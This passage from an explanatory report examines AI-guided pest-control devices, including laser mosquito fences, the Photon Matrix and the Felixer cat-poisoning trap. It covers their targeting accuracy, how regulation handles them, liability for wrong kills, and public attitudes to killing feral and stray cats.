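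Wingbeat frequency also varies within a species, partly because insects tend to beat their wings faster in warm air, so the ranges of related species can overlap even when their averages differ. Popular Science reports that a sensor from the University of California, Riverside, was 80% to 99% accurate, depending on the species. One of the researchers said that frequency alone was not enough.

Combining wingbeats with other information improves identification. Graber, in *Lasers ID Insects by Wing Beats*, reports 99% accuracy among six species when researchers added location and time of day. But location and time can't help a device spare a harmless species that flies in the same place at the same hour as its target. Gebru (2018) instead used polarised light at two wavelengths to measure features such as the glossiness of the wings. Some of these measurements are useful because, unlike apparent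 size, they hardly change with the direction the insect is facing.

The published evidence that the fence itself can tell species apart by wingbeat is limited. *Laser system for identification, tracking, and control of flying insects* (Mullen, Rutschman and colleagues, 2016) presents data on only two species, the psyllid and a malaria mosquito. Keller and colleagues selected targets by silhouette size in their 2020 tests, so those tests add no evidence about wingbeats.

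### How much light kills a mosquito?

In *Laser induced mortality of Anopheles stephensi mosquitoes* (2016), Keller, Leahy and colleagues fired lasers at anaesthetised female mosquitoes to find the lethal dose, using 84 mosquitoes for each setting. After 24 hours, they counted those that were dead or could no longer stand or fly properly. They measured the dose as fluence, the energy delivered per square centimetre, and calculated the LD90, the dose expected to kill or disable 90% of the mosquitoes.

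The laser power needed for a given dose is

power = fluence × beam area ÷ pulse duration.

For green light, the LD90 was 1.78 joules per square centimetre. Delivering that dose in a 25-millisecond pulse with a beam 2.3 millimetres wide (0.0415 square centimetres) requires 1.78 × 0.0415 ÷ 0.025, or just under 3 watts.

The 2020 study repeated the measurements on mosquitoes flying in clear boxes 2 metres from the laser. The figures below are LD90s in joules per square centimetre, for beams of similar width and pulses of about 25 milliseconds.

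| Light | Anaesthetised mosquitoes | Flying mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|
| Green (532 nm) | 1.78 | 1.6 |
| Infrared, about 1,000 nm | 5.57 | 12.9 |
| Infrared, about 1,500 nm | 4.02 | 11.7 |
| Far infrared (10,600 nm) | 1.06 | Not tested |

Wavelength matters because light harms the insect only if its body absorbs the light and heats up. Pigments in the mosquito absorb green light well, and water absorbs far infrared very well, but both absorb light near 1,000 nanometres poorly. Keller and colleagues could not explain why flying mosquitoes needed more than twice as much infrared light as anaesthetised ones.

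Fewer mosquitoes died when the team delivered the same energy over 50 or 100 milliseconds instead of 25, probably because heat leaked out of the target area and the tracking became less accurate.

Few mosquitoes died at once from a 3-watt green pulse. About three-quarters woke from the anaesthetic unable to stand or fly properly and died over the rest of the day. A shorter pulse at 8.5 watts produced a puff of smoke and killed more of them immediately. Keller and colleagues treat the two results as largely equivalent, since a disabled mosquito can't spread disease. That is reasonable for disease control, but it ignores the difference between a quick death and a slow one, which matters if insects can suffer.

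### Protecting people's eyes

Green light kills flying mosquitoes with the least power of the wavelengths tested, but the eye focuses it onto the retina, where even a weak laser can cause permanent damage. Water at the front of the eye absorbs most light near 1,500 nanometres before it reaches the retina. The developers therefore chose a 1,550-nanometre laser, although killing a flying mosquito at about that wavelength takes roughly seven times the dose needed with green light.

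The 25-watt pulse delivers 0.625 joules. If the beam is 2.5 millimetres wide, as in the earlier tests, that is about 12.7 joules per square centimetre, only slightly above the LD90 of 11.7. That leaves little energy to spare if the laser hits off centre.

A strong enough beam can burn the surface of the eye even if it can't reach the retina. The design includes a backstop to absorb shots that miss, and a separate sensor that prevents the laser from firing when a person or large animal comes near. In 2020, Keller and colleagues were still refining this safety system.

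### What did the fence kill?

The 2020 study included a short demonstration at 30 metres, in which the laser killed all 15 mosquitoes tested. With a sample this small, the true survival rate could be as high as about 18%.

Patt and colleagues then tested the full-size fence inside a long screened building in a Florida citrus grove. They released insects on one side of the fence and counted how many they recovered on the other side an hour later. For the mosquito tests, a volunteer sat among the traps with a small patch of thigh exposed. Sixty-one mosquitoes landed on the patch with the laser off, and three landed with it on.

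| Insect | Released | Recovered, laser off | Recovered, laser on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever mosquito | 350 | 134 (38.3%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Asian citrus psyllid, first laser test | 600 | 112 (18.7%) | 22 (3.7%) |
| Asian citrus psyllid, second laser test | 600 | Same comparison | 14 (2.3%) |

The recovery rates with the laser on overstate its effect, because most of the insects never reached the traps or the volunteer even with it off. Compared with the laser-off tests, the fence reduced the number getting through by about 98% for mosquitoes and by 80% and 88% for psyllids. These are still strong results, but the team ran only one mosquito test in each mode. Most of the researchers worked for Global Health Labs, which developed this version of the fence.

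The fence did worse against psyllids because the developers had designed it for targets the size of a mosquito. Psyllids may also be more likely to fly over the fence outdoors. Most of the mosquitoes flew below about 1.5 metres, but the psyllids showed no preferred height apart from a cluster near the ceiling.

For a more realistic test, the team removed the screens from the middle of the building so that local insects could fly through. At dusk, the fence detected more than 1,000 insects a minute. Releasing 10,000 mosquitoes at a time made no clear difference to the count. There were noticeably fewer flying insects while the laser was on than on later days when it was off.

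Patt and colleagues see this as a sign that the laser works even among large numbers of insects. But if 10,000 extra mosquitoes hardly changed the count, killing them can't explain why it fell markedly. Either the laser killed many local insects, some of which may have been wild mosquitoes, or fewer insects happened to fly on those days. The paper doesn't report which species the laser hit.

Other researchers have used cameras to aim lasers at insects. One team shot down flying mosquitoes from 20 centimetres away, and another built a robot that moves along rows of crops and fires at aphids on the plants. Laser pulses can also kill cockroaches, which are much larger.

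### Would it spare a bee?

To test whether the fence spares harmless insects, Patt and colleagues released ten male orchid bees in the building for an hour with the laser on. All ten survived. But as in the example of ten kea, this result rules out only a death rate above about 26%.

The test was also easy, because size alone could separate the mosquitoes, which were 4 to 7 millimetres long, from the bees. The paper gives the bee's length as 1.3 millimetres, evidently a slip for centimetres, since it also describes the bee as close in size to a honeybee. Speed could not have separated the two insects reliably, because the mosquitoes typically flew at 0.4 to 1 metre a second and the bees at 0.5 to 2.5.

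Midges would be a much harder test, because many are about the size and shape of a mosquito but don't bite. Patt and colleagues acknowledge that the fence needs more outdoor tests to show that it can tell pests from other insects.

Published error rates for pollinators come from systems that don't kill. Physics World reports that researchers in Dublin used radar to measure the wingbeats of insects in a plastic box. Their program distinguished bees from wasps with 96% accuracy and identified five species of bee and wasp with 85% accuracy.

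A lethal fence would need to be far more accurate. If 1,000 harmless insects flew through it each minute, as might happen at dusk in Florida, and the program misclassified 1% of them as targets, the laser would shoot ten a minute, or 600 an hour. An insecticide might well kill more harmless insects, so the fence could still be an improvement, but comparing the two requires data on what the fence hits outdoors.

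### Mosquito lasers for the home

The Photon Matrix, a portable mosquito laser from a start-up in Changzhou, China, appeared on a crowdfunding site in 2025. New Atlas (2025) advised scepticism because the device was still a prototype and the campaign did not name a company. The campaign still raised about $2.9 million, according to My Modern Met's *Portable Device Tracks and Eliminates Mosquitoes With AI-Powered Cameras and Lasers*. The company says mass production began in August 2026. The indoor version costs $988 and the outdoor version $1,088.

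The device locates a small object with LiDAR and radar, checks it with a camera and fires at its wings. The figures below for the Photonic Fence come from tests, while those for the Photon Matrix are mostly the maker's claims.

| | Photonic Fence | Photon Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 30 m | 6 m |
| Maximum rate of fire | 7 insects a second | 30 insects a second |
| Length of pulse | 25 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
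| Wavelength | 1,550 nm | 976 nm indoors, 450 nm outdoors |
| Targets | Species in a database | Objects of 2 to 20 mm, moving at up to 1 m a second |

Los Andes' *Tecnología extrema en China*, published before production began, reported that no independent test had confirmed the device's accuracy or speed. In *Futuristic mosquito-zapping laser now available to buy, video shows device in action*, Tom's Hardware found the company's videos promising but still wanted independent reviews.

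According to Blaze Media's *An anti-mosquito Iron Dome may be the next leap in pest-control tech*, the company says the device ignores bees and butterflies because they fly differently, and can't kill houseflies, wasps or moths because they are larger and faster than mosquitoes. But the company's size range extends above 7 millimetres, which takes in insects larger than the mosquitoes in the Florida tests, and a honeybee would fit within it. Some of the Florida bees also flew slower than 1 metre a second, and a bee hovering at a flower hardly moves. The camera might reject such a bee, but Business Today's *Forget mosquito coils* describes the camera as checking only for "a small flying target".

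Eye safety is a bigger concern with the dome than with the fence. *Photon Matrix Anti-Mosquito Laser Dome* (2026) gives the wavelengths as 976 and 450 nanometres, and the eye focuses both onto the retina. The indoor beam is also invisible. A pulse of a hundredth of a second limits the injury, but it ends before anyone can protect their eyes by blinking or looking away.

Safety therefore depends on the device not firing when someone is in the way. The company says its camera recognises people and pets, and that the laser switches off if no solid background is within range to stop the beam. A mirror, though solid, would reflect the beam. Los Andes reported that the company was still seeking European and American approvals. Tom's Hardware later wrote that the device had passed "stringent certifications", but did not name them.

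### Too fast and too many to approve

My Modern Met mentions the worry that such a laser fires faster than a person could intervene. A mosquito flying straight through the Photonic Fence at 0.4 to 1 metre a second is inside it for 0.3 to 0.75 seconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light and longer to identify a blurred silhouette, so the mosquito would usually be gone before anyone pressed a button.

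A wider fence would give people more time, but there would still be too many insects for them to review. In an early test, the laser typically fired at one or two mosquitoes a second, or 3,600 to 7,200 an hour. If a person took two seconds over each picture, approving one hour's shots would take two to four hours.

People can still choose the target species, limit the laser to certain hours, switch it off and check a sample of its kills. The fence saves each tracked insect's flight path, size and sample images, but a silhouette may not be enough to identify a species. In the Florida tests, the team put sticky mats under the fence to catch the insects that fell. An entomologist could identify 300 bodies chosen at random from such mats, and if all were targets, the share of wrong kills would probably be below 1%.

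A person can still decide whether to kill a single mosquito in a bedroom. The Bzigo Iris, a $339 device that New Atlas suggested as an alternative to the Photon Matrix, points out a mosquito with a harmless light and leaves the owner to swat it.

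## Who approves an autonomous poisoning or trapping device, and what must it prove?

Australian authorities regulate the Felixer mainly through its poison. The national pesticide regulator registers the cartridge of 1080 gel, and the states decide who may buy cartridges and where they may use them. A New Zealand trap that kills by force does not need that kind of approval because it contains no poison.

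Authorities ask for some evidence that a device targets the right animals. Someone usually has to run it unarmed at the site first. But hardly any of the rules require a new test when the manufacturer changes the program that selects targets, and the Felixer's manufacturer changes it often.

### What the Australian regulator registered

APVMA's *Commonwealth of Australia Gazette* (2023) dates the registration of the "Felixer Cartridge (1080)" to 22 February 2023, but Pedler and colleagues date it to late 2022, when New South Wales issued its own order on the cartridges. The applicant was Ecological Horizons, which developed the Felixer. The cartridge is a restricted product, so sellers may supply it only to people authorised to use it under state law.

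The notice specifies a gel containing 2.67 grams of 1080 per litre, so an 8-milligram dose takes up 3 millilitres. It is much less exact about how the device chooses an animal. It describes only a trap that fires when it detects a target, and names no model, sensor or software version. The registration therefore seems to cover the older LiDAR units as well as the AI ones, although *Feral cat management tool* warns that old units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, malleefowl (large ground-nesting birds), Cape Barren geese and small dogs.

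A Felixer can also work as programmed when it fires at an animal its poison is not approved for use on. The product's stated purpose in the notice is to control feral cats, but its software has also treated foxes as targets. *Felixer grooming traps*, the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group's guide to the state's rules, lists testing the device on foxes as an example of off-label use.

Before registration, people could use the cartridges only under a trial permit. NSW EPA (2020) allowed cartridges with 8 to 12 milligrams of 1080 in New South Wales, as long as the poison came under that permit. Pedler and colleagues also needed approval from a university animal ethics committee, a state scientific licence and a risk assessment by the parks service. The parks service restricted the team to conservative mode for two years, which is the clearest case of an authority controlling how a Felixer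 decides.

Routine users face fewer ethics checks than researchers. In Western Australia, people using an armed Felixer for ordinary cat control don't need ethics approval, while researchers must ask an ethics committee for advice. This is normal for pest control, but it means the device gets the most outside scrutiny during trials and less once it is in general use.

### What does the 0.5% limit measure?

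*Feral cat management tool* lists conditions that appear to come from the cartridge's label. Users must complete the Felixer training before they receive cartridges. They must run the device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, and they may not arm it if "greater than 0.5% off-target species have been incorrectly identified as targets". They also may not arm it during dingo whelping season where dingoes are present and protected, presumably because a pup could pass below the top sensor that excludes adult dogs.

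A Felixer can hold 20 cartridges, but the regulator allows only ten at a time unless monthly servicing is impractical. This limits the damage a faulty program can do, since after ten firings the device can't fire again until a person reloads it.

The 0.5% limit does test the software's decisions, but the guide's wording leaves the denominator unclear, and the choice matters a lot. The comparison below applies four readings of the limit to the desert trial's results. It is only illustrative, because those results came from armed firings rather than photo-only operation.

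| Reading | Result in the desert trial | Within 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all non-target passes | 11 of about 16,280 (0.07%) | Yes |
| Share of passes by identified non-target animals | 10 of about 9,400 (0.1%) | Yes |
| Share of passes by each species | Red kangaroos, 8 of 1,191 (0.67%) | No |
| Share of species | 3 of more than 50 (up to 6%) | No |

The last reading is the most literal, but the regulator can hardly have meant it, because a single mistake would break the limit at any site with fewer than 200 species. The first is the easiest to calculate but gives the weakest protection, because every passing mouse and car improves the device's result. A limit for each species would protect rare animals much better but would be much harder to test.

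Two weeks is too short to test it under any reading. The desert Felixers recorded about 3.5 non-target passes a night, so one device would record about 49 in two weeks. A single mistake in 49 passes is already 2%, which means that the device passes only if it makes none. Suppose its true error rate is 1%, twice the limit. If the passes are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes is

0.99⁴⁹ = 61%.

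A device with twice the error rate the rule allows would probably pass. Over four weeks, the minimum in Western Australia, its chance of passing falls to about 37%. One desert Felixer would take about 24 weeks to record the roughly 600 error-free passes needed to rule out an error rate above 0.5%. Getting results for a single species takes even longer. In the fenced reserve, each device recorded only about six bilby passes in two weeks.

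Pooling data from several devices over a longer period provides much stronger evidence. NRM South's *Feral Cat Control Update* (2023) describes a four-month non-lethal trial of five Felixers on Bruny Island, off Tasmania. The devices detected over 1,700 non-target animals, including quolls, potoroos, wallabies and birds, and classed none as a target. By the rule of three, an overall error rate above about 0.18% is therefore unlikely, which is well within the limit, but this doesn't show that the rate is as low for each species. The devices also recognised all 11 cats they detected, although with so few cats the true rate could be as low as about 76%.

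The Bruny project planned to run its three devices in non-lethal mode for a further two weeks immediately before arming them, and it set a stricter rule than 0.5%. Staff would deactivate a device at once if its photographs showed that it had identified any non-target animal as a target. In photo-only mode, staff can apply this rule before any animal is harmed, but an armed device fires when it makes a wrong identification, so the gel has already hit the animal by the time someone looks at the photograph.

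### State rules on who, where and with what warning

NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) sets out the New South Wales rules in the most detail. A trained control officer, usually a public servant, must assess the user and the place before handing over cartridges. The user must notify every landholder whose boundary is within a kilometre of the area at least 72 hours beforehand, and again every six months. The notice must warn that the poison may affect pets and working dogs, and explain what to do if the device fires at the wrong animal. Signs must stand at the entrances and every five kilometres along public roads that border or cross the area.

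The order defines a Felixer by its developer and its supplier, Thylation, so an upgrade could change which animals the device fires at and it would still legally be a Felixer. However, the control officer's risk assessment may include safety measures that users must follow. An officer could apparently require a particular mode, or a new photo-only period after each upgrade, without changing the order.

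Users also have to complete a training course that Thylation runs. This is sensible because the company knows its machine better than anyone, but it means a firm with a commercial interest is teaching people how to judge the risks.

Western Australia has the strongest check on the software's decisions. According to a July 2023 summary by the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group, applicants must run the device in photo-only mode for four weeks and send the results to the state's risk assessor. They receive a voucher to buy the poison only after the assessment is complete, so someone other than the user sees the evidence before the device can kill anything. The state also requires a double-locked hood, a site out of public view, and 1080 training for everyone who holds a key.

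Victoria took longer to approve the Felixer. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that the state government authorised the device, apparently in November 2025, for use against feral cats in certain areas of Crown land. To use it, senior managers of public land need a permit from Agriculture Victoria. The restriction to Crown land follows from a July 2018 decision, described in DELWP's *The Feral Cat Declaration*, to declare the feral cat a pest on specified Crown land but not on private land. Farmers in Victoria therefore can't use a Felixer, however low its error rate.

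Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's upper house, asked the environment minister in December 2025 to revoke the approval. In Parliament of Victoria's *Cat management* (2025), she says the agriculture minister promised in 2023 to keep the device out of the state's cat strategy, and that she learned of the reversal from a Facebook post. If so, the government changed its position on an automated killing device without first telling parliament.

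Tasmania has particular reason to be cautious with the Felixer, which often mistakes devils for cats. NRE Tasmania's *Approved method of carcass disposal*, a permit valid from July 2025 to July 2030, lists Felixer projects on Bruny Island, King Island, Three Hummock Island and several smaller islands. None of the projects is on the main island, where most wild devils live. The permit only allows people to leave carcasses where they fall, so it does not ban Felixers elsewhere. But the list is consistent with a policy of using them where devils are unlikely to pass.

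Keeping the device away from Tasmanian devils is a better safeguard than any accuracy rate, because it doesn't depend on the software and an upgrade can't undo it.

### How New Zealand approves poisons and traps

New Zealand also regulates poisons closely. The label of a 1080 pellet bait from Pestoff (2022) carries an approval number under the country's hazardous substances law and instructions to burn or bury poisoned carcasses where practicable. Connovation's *Feral Cat Toxins* says customers need a Controlled Substance Licence to buy, store or use the company's cat poison, and that the company must see and record the licence before a sale. Poison sprayers such as the Spitfire also need the environmental regulator's approval.

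A trap with a kill bar does not fall under any of these rules. The main national standard for it is the welfare committee's guideline on testing traps, which sets out a test of how quickly a trap makes an animal permanently unconscious. The Multi-trap received Class A, the grade for the fastest traps. New Zealand law does not require a manufacturer to pass the test before selling a trap, and the test does not cover the classifier.

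Approval requirements also depend on where a trap is used. The Department of Conservation lists the trap systems allowed on public conservation land and must assess and approve each new one. Control is much weaker elsewhere. Boffa Miskell's *Guidance on appropriate ground-based pest animal control in kea habitat* (2022) calls ground-based trapping in kea habitat "largely unregulated", in contrast to the tight rules on dropping poison from aircraft. The Kea Conservation Trust's guide grades traps by their risk to kea, and the grades can change when more birds die or a manufacturer adds a safety feature. But the guide is only advice, so a landowner in the mountains could apparently buy an AI trap and arm it without waiting for approval.

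The guidelines for calling a tool "kea safe" come closest to a test of the whole device, including its program. The Kea Recovery Group wants trials to run with the lethal function disabled, for example by locking the kill bar, until the tool is shown to be safe. On the group's form, applicants are asked to state in advance how many individual kea they hope to observe and how many encounters they expect. The group also advises on the number of sites and can direct testers to places where many kea wear leg bands, which help observers tell the birds apart.

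The form even has a place to record the device's firmware (its built-in software), so an investigator could find out which version the kea encountered. But the guidelines have no procedure for a trap whose firmware changes after the trial, so a "kea safe" judgement based on one version could still apply to the next.

### Pig baits and cyanide in the United States

American regulation of poison devices has mostly concerned chemicals, distances and signs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered the warfarin pig bait Kaput in 2017. Texas then tried to introduce Kaput by an emergency rule, but a wild pig meat processor sued and a court put the rule on hold. The manufacturer withdrew the bait's Texas registration. Licensed applicators can now buy Kaput in Texas, but HOGGONE, a nitrite bait, still lacks EPA approval.

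The M-44, an older device used mainly against coyotes, is a spring-loaded tube in the ground with a scented head. It shoots sodium cyanide into the mouth of any animal that tugs on it. In March 2017, a 14-year-old boy in Idaho set one off while walking his dog. The cyanide killed the dog and made the boy ill.

In 2019, the EPA responded by widening the buffers for M-44s, generally prohibiting them within 600 feet (about 180 metres) of a home or 300 feet of a public road or path. It also required more warning signs. Congress later barred the agriculture department's predator-control agency from spending its 2024 budget on the devices.

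The EPA could regulate only the M-44's surroundings, because the device can't recognise a dog or a child. Signs don't help a dog that runs ahead of its owner. For a device that identifies animals, a regulator could also require proof that it doesn't fire at dogs or people. New South Wales still relies on the older approach of notices and signs for the Felixer, and it should probably keep them even if the software improves, because they can prevent harm when the classifier fails.

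US pesticide law treats a pest killer that works physically rather than chemically, such as an insect laser, as a "device", which its maker doesn't have to register before sale. The law bars the maker from making false claims about it, but a regulator would normally examine a claim such as "ignores bees" only after the product had reached the market.

Trap-check laws in many American states require trappers to visit their traps at fixed intervals, often daily. The states differ on the interval and on whether a remote alert can replace a visit. New Zealand law requires daily inspection of traps that catch animals alive. These rules are meant to keep animals from waiting in traps for days. A working sensor that reports a closed gate within minutes serves that purpose better than a daily visit, but the absence of an alert could mean either an empty trap or a flat battery. A sensible rule could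 accept remote monitoring only if the trap also regularly signals that it is working, and require a visit whenever that signal stops.

### Who tests the next version of the software?

Pedler and colleagues went through 11 firmware upgrades, about one every 12 weeks. The manufacturer made them in response to results from sites across Australia, and sometimes because it had to change components. It also upgraded the AI model's identification program several times as new data came in. The Western Australian guide lists software and hardware upgrades among the benefits of the lease.

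Most of these changes were probably improvements. But a program that is better on average can be worse for a particular species, and retraining has made some camera-trap classifiers less accurate at their own sites. The result of a March test that used only photos is therefore weak evidence about the version running in July.

| Check | What it examines | What happens after an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
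| Australian cartridge registration | Poison, dose and intended use | Registration names no software version |
| Photo-only period on site | The device's choices among local animals | No stated duty to repeat it |
| New South Wales order | User, site, notice and signs | Same legal device |
| New Zealand Class A | How quickly the trap kills | Not affected by the classifier |
| "Kea safe" trial | How kea and the disarmed device interact | Form records the version, but no retest rule |

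Repeating the two-week trial after every upgrade would take about a sixth of the time between upgrades, and a four-week trial would take a third. A manager would lose many nights of cat control to test changes that mostly concern batteries or menus. Some managers might reasonably leave a working device on its old version.

A cheaper method is to test new software on recordings of past encounters. Felixers record a photograph and movement data each time an animal passes, and the manufacturer stores these records from across the country in a database. Before releasing a new version, the company could run it on thousands of recorded passes by bilbies, Tasmanian devils, koalas and lambs and publish how many it would have fired at. The regulator could keep some of the recordings secret so that developers couldn't tune the software to the test. It could then require site trials only for upgrades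 that change which animals the device targets.

Replaying 5,000 recorded animal passes would reveal far more about a new version than testing one device in the desert for two weeks. However, stored pictures from an old camera are a poor test of a new one, and the records include only animals that set off the sensors at the time. They also include few passes by the rarest species.

### Does general AI law reach these devices?

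The European Union's AI Act of 2024 would probably count a species classifier as an AI system, because it infers the species from its input and a machine acts on the result. That status alone brings few duties. The demanding rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by the danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing, but not killing animals.

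A trap or laser that could injure a person may have to meet European product-safety rules, including those for machinery. But a trap that was safe for people would not be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act just because it killed a hundred protected birds. The Act requires providers to report serious harm to the environment, but only for systems already classed as high-risk.

European law does not govern a Felixer in Queensland or a possum trap in Otago. Pesticide and wildlife agencies are better placed to set the rules because they already know the species and issue the permits, but they would need to add some expertise in testing software.

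### Who answers for a wrong kill?

Breaking the New South Wales order can cost an individual up to A$60,000 and a company up to A$120,000. These penalties are for failing to follow its conditions, such as by using the cartridges without the required notice or signs. If a user follows every condition and the Felixer still fires at a neighbour's dog, the user may not have broken the order. Such accidents were expected, since the order requires the notice to neighbours to include advice on getting a vet. The order does not displace other laws, which could still apply.

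The Tasmanian permit is similarly lenient. Project staff must report "excessive unexplained deaths or illness among non-target species", and they must keep records for five years and show them to the chief veterinary officer on request. A single quoll death after a recorded misfiring would be neither excessive nor unexplained, so staff would not have to report it under this condition. To know the true error rate of armed devices, authorities need a report of every wrong firing, just as the Department of Conservation asks for a report of every kea that a control tool harms.

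A dog's owner could sue, but to succeed in negligence would generally have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. That would be fairly easy against a user who armed a device after it had misidentified dogs in photo-only mode. It would be much harder if the device had passed its trial and then made one of the rare mistakes that everyone expected.

The owner might have a stronger claim against the manufacturer. The Australian Consumer Law can make a manufacturer liable for damage from a product with a safety defect, without proof of carelessness, and its definition of goods includes animals. The question would be whether the device was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A known error rate of one in a thousand might weaken the owner's case, particularly if the manufacturer had disclosed it. Wild animals such as bilbies have no owner to bring such a claim, so they depend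 on the authorities to act.

Manufacturers of ordinary baits try to limit their responsibility. The label on Pestoff's 1080 pellets disclaims liability beyond what statute requires, on the grounds that the company cannot control how people use the product. That argument is fair for a bag of pellets but much weaker for a Felixer, because Thylation leases out the machine, trains its users and supplies the program that controls when it fires. If the program causes a wrong kill after an upgrade, the company had more control over that kill than the ranger who switched the device on.

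An investigator apportioning blame would need to know which software version was running, which mode the user had chosen and what the sensors recorded. Regulators could require manufacturers to add the version and mode to the record a Felixer already keeps of each pass, and to hand over the records when a device fires at the wrong animal.

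## Do the public and pet owners accept automated cat killing?

Most people surveyed in New Zealand and Australia want feral cats controlled, but fewer choose killing, and people are less willing to have strays killed than feral cats. This is a problem for a device such as the Felixer, which can recognise a cat but cannot tell whether it is feral, a stray or a pet.

### What a camera cannot see

In Kinship's *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050*, Christine Sumner, a scientist at the animal welfare charity SPCA New Zealand, distinguishes three groups of cats. Companion cats live with people, strays live among people and depend on them at least indirectly, and feral cats have no relationship with people. Morgan-Shae's *How we treat cats shows the health of a nation* quotes a similar Australian definition, under which feral cats live away from people and get no food from them, even from rubbish bins.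 A photograph doesn't show where a cat lives or who feeds it, so a pet tabby out at night looks much like a feral one.

People also struggle to tell feral cats from pets. Sumner points out that any stressed cat can act aggressively, so a frightened pet in a cage may seem feral. But a cage trap, unlike a Felixer, lets people scan the cat for a microchip or keep it while they look for an owner. In the Tasmanian town of Zeehan, staff checked cage traps for pets to return to their owners, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Zeehan’s feral cat issue worsens as trap tamperers disrupt control efforts*.

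The accuracy figures from Felixer trials don't measure the risk to pet cats, because the trials count every cat as a target. In the fenced-paddock trial, Moseby and colleagues required fewer than 5% of firings to be at non-targets, partly to show that people could use the device safely on the edges of towns. A Felixer in a suburb could meet that standard even if it fired only at pet cats.

### Which pets do the safeguards miss?

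A pet can wear a Bluetooth tag that switches the Felixer off for a minute whenever the pet is within 30 metres. Bettink and colleagues ran the first field trial of these tags, with the devices in photo-only mode. The tags blocked all ten firings at two pet cats on a farm. The result is promising, but ten firings are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four, and one cat lost its tag along with its collar.

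The tags don't protect strays, or pets whose owners have never heard of the device. They also make the Felixer less effective, since a feral cat can walk past safely while a nearby tag keeps the device off. Bettink and colleagues recommend placing Felixers near farm sheds, where many cats pass, but a tagged farm cat asleep in the shed could keep the device off for much of the night.

Label and state rules also limit how close to houses users may put a Felixer. This distance protects pets that stay near home, but not those that roam, get lost or are abandoned, and it may not protect farm cats. At least 36 and perhaps as many as 70 cats passed the Felixers around Dryandra, many of them near farm buildings, where some landholders keep cats to catch rodents. Some of these cats may belong to the farm even if they rarely go near the house.

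Signs let people walking dogs put the dog on a lead or turn back, but they don't protect a cat out alone at night. Notices to neighbours give owners a chance to keep a cat indoors or ask for a tag. However, a notice sent to a landholder may never reach the tenant who owns the cat, and a cat may come from outside the notified area.

Keeping a cat indoors or in an enclosure protects it even if every other safeguard fails, and also protects wildlife from the cat. Bettink and colleagues strongly recommend containment because cats can lose their tags, and Sumner also advises it. However, RSPCA's *Feral cats and cat management* calls round-the-clock containment unachievable for cats that have no owner or that people look after but don't consider their own.

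According to Sumner, developers are also working on traps that do not go off if they detect a microchip. Unlike a collar, a microchip cannot slip off. But a microchip reader usually has to be within a few centimetres of the chip, so this approach suits a trap that a cat puts its head into better than a Felixer, which fires across a track. These traps would not protect pets without a chip.

### If the gel hits a pet

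There is no antidote to 1080. A vet can try to remove the poison before the animal absorbs it, and can treat seizures and other symptoms. An owner who sees gel on a pet should therefore stop it from licking its coat and get help immediately, without waiting for signs of illness.

Very little gel can kill a small dog. Wayne and colleagues give an LD50 for dogs of 0.11 milligrams per kilogram, which for a 5-kilogram dog is 0.55 milligrams, or about 7% of a cartridge. They consider small dogs, which can pass below the top sensor, at high risk of being targeted.

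Newer Felixers with cameras may be safer for dogs. Around Dryandra, the devices classified none of 181 dog passes as targets, and the dogs tested included pugs and a Chihuahua. But the 181 passes include some by large dogs, which were never at much risk.

A poisoned cat can die hours later and far from the device, so its owner may never find out why it did not come home. The owner could learn what happened from the Felixer's photograph, but only if the person running the device showed it to the neighbours.

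Reports on the desert, fenced-paddock and jarrah forest trials list no pets among the animals that armed Felixers fired at. This is weak evidence that pets are safe, because the trials took place mainly in parks, forests and fenced reserves. The researchers could also have counted an untagged pet cat as a feral one.

### Support for control is not support for killing

*A Survey of Public Opinion on Cat (Felis catus) Predation*, published in 2017, surveyed about 1,000 New Zealanders, and 85% agreed that someone should act to control feral cats. The researchers asked participants what should be done. They then explained lethal methods and trap-neuter-return (catching cats, sterilising them and letting them go) and let participants change their answers.

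| Preferred action on feral cats | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal methods | 39% | 33% |
| Trap-neuter-return | 9% | 22% |
| Other non-killing methods | 8% | 5% |
| Something else | 17% | 19% |
| Don't know | 11% | 4% |

Killing remained the most popular choice, but the percentages appear to be of the whole sample. If so, fewer than half of those who wanted action chose lethal methods, even before the explanation.

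People are less willing to have strays killed. Rand, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Strategies for Managing Stray Cats*, surveyed 305 patients and staff at medical and dental practices in Brisbane. For managing urban strays, 79% preferred trap-neuter-return and 18% wanted to continue the council's programme, which killed about 1,000 cats a year. The researchers told respondents about trap-neuter-return before asking, which may have increased support for it but probably doesn't account for a gap that large.

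Farnworth, Campbell and Adams (2011) surveyed 354 New Zealanders for *What's in a Name?* and found that respondents considered lethal control more acceptable for feral cats than for strays, and non-lethal control more acceptable for strays. Their ratings depended more on the perceived benefits for conservation, the risk of disease and the welfare of pet cats than on the welfare of the cats being controlled. A Felixer treats feral and stray cats the same, so someone who accepts it killing a feral cat may object if it kills a stray.

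Australians generally support feral cat control, according to *The Implications of Policies on the Welfare of Free-Roaming Cats*, a review of policy and attitudes. Opponents tend to prefer non-lethal methods and consider lethal ones inhumane. *Understanding Australia's national feral cat control effort* collected information from 134 organisations and 2,618 individuals, but it sought out those relevant to cat control, so it is a poor guide to public opinion.

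Acceptance also depends on whether the aim is ongoing control or eradication. Faunalytics' *What Trade-Offs Will The Public Accept In Predator Control Debates?* summarises a survey that asked people to choose between methods with different drawbacks. For ongoing control, respondents cared more about avoiding severe pain than avoiding environmental harm. For eradication, they cared more about risks to other species than about severe pain. Between 4% and 25% rejected both options, depending on the question.

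That result could count against the Felixer, which seems to keep cat numbers down in open country only while it stays in place. If people judge ongoing killing more by the pain it causes, they may still object to deaths that take hours, even though the device spares kangaroos.

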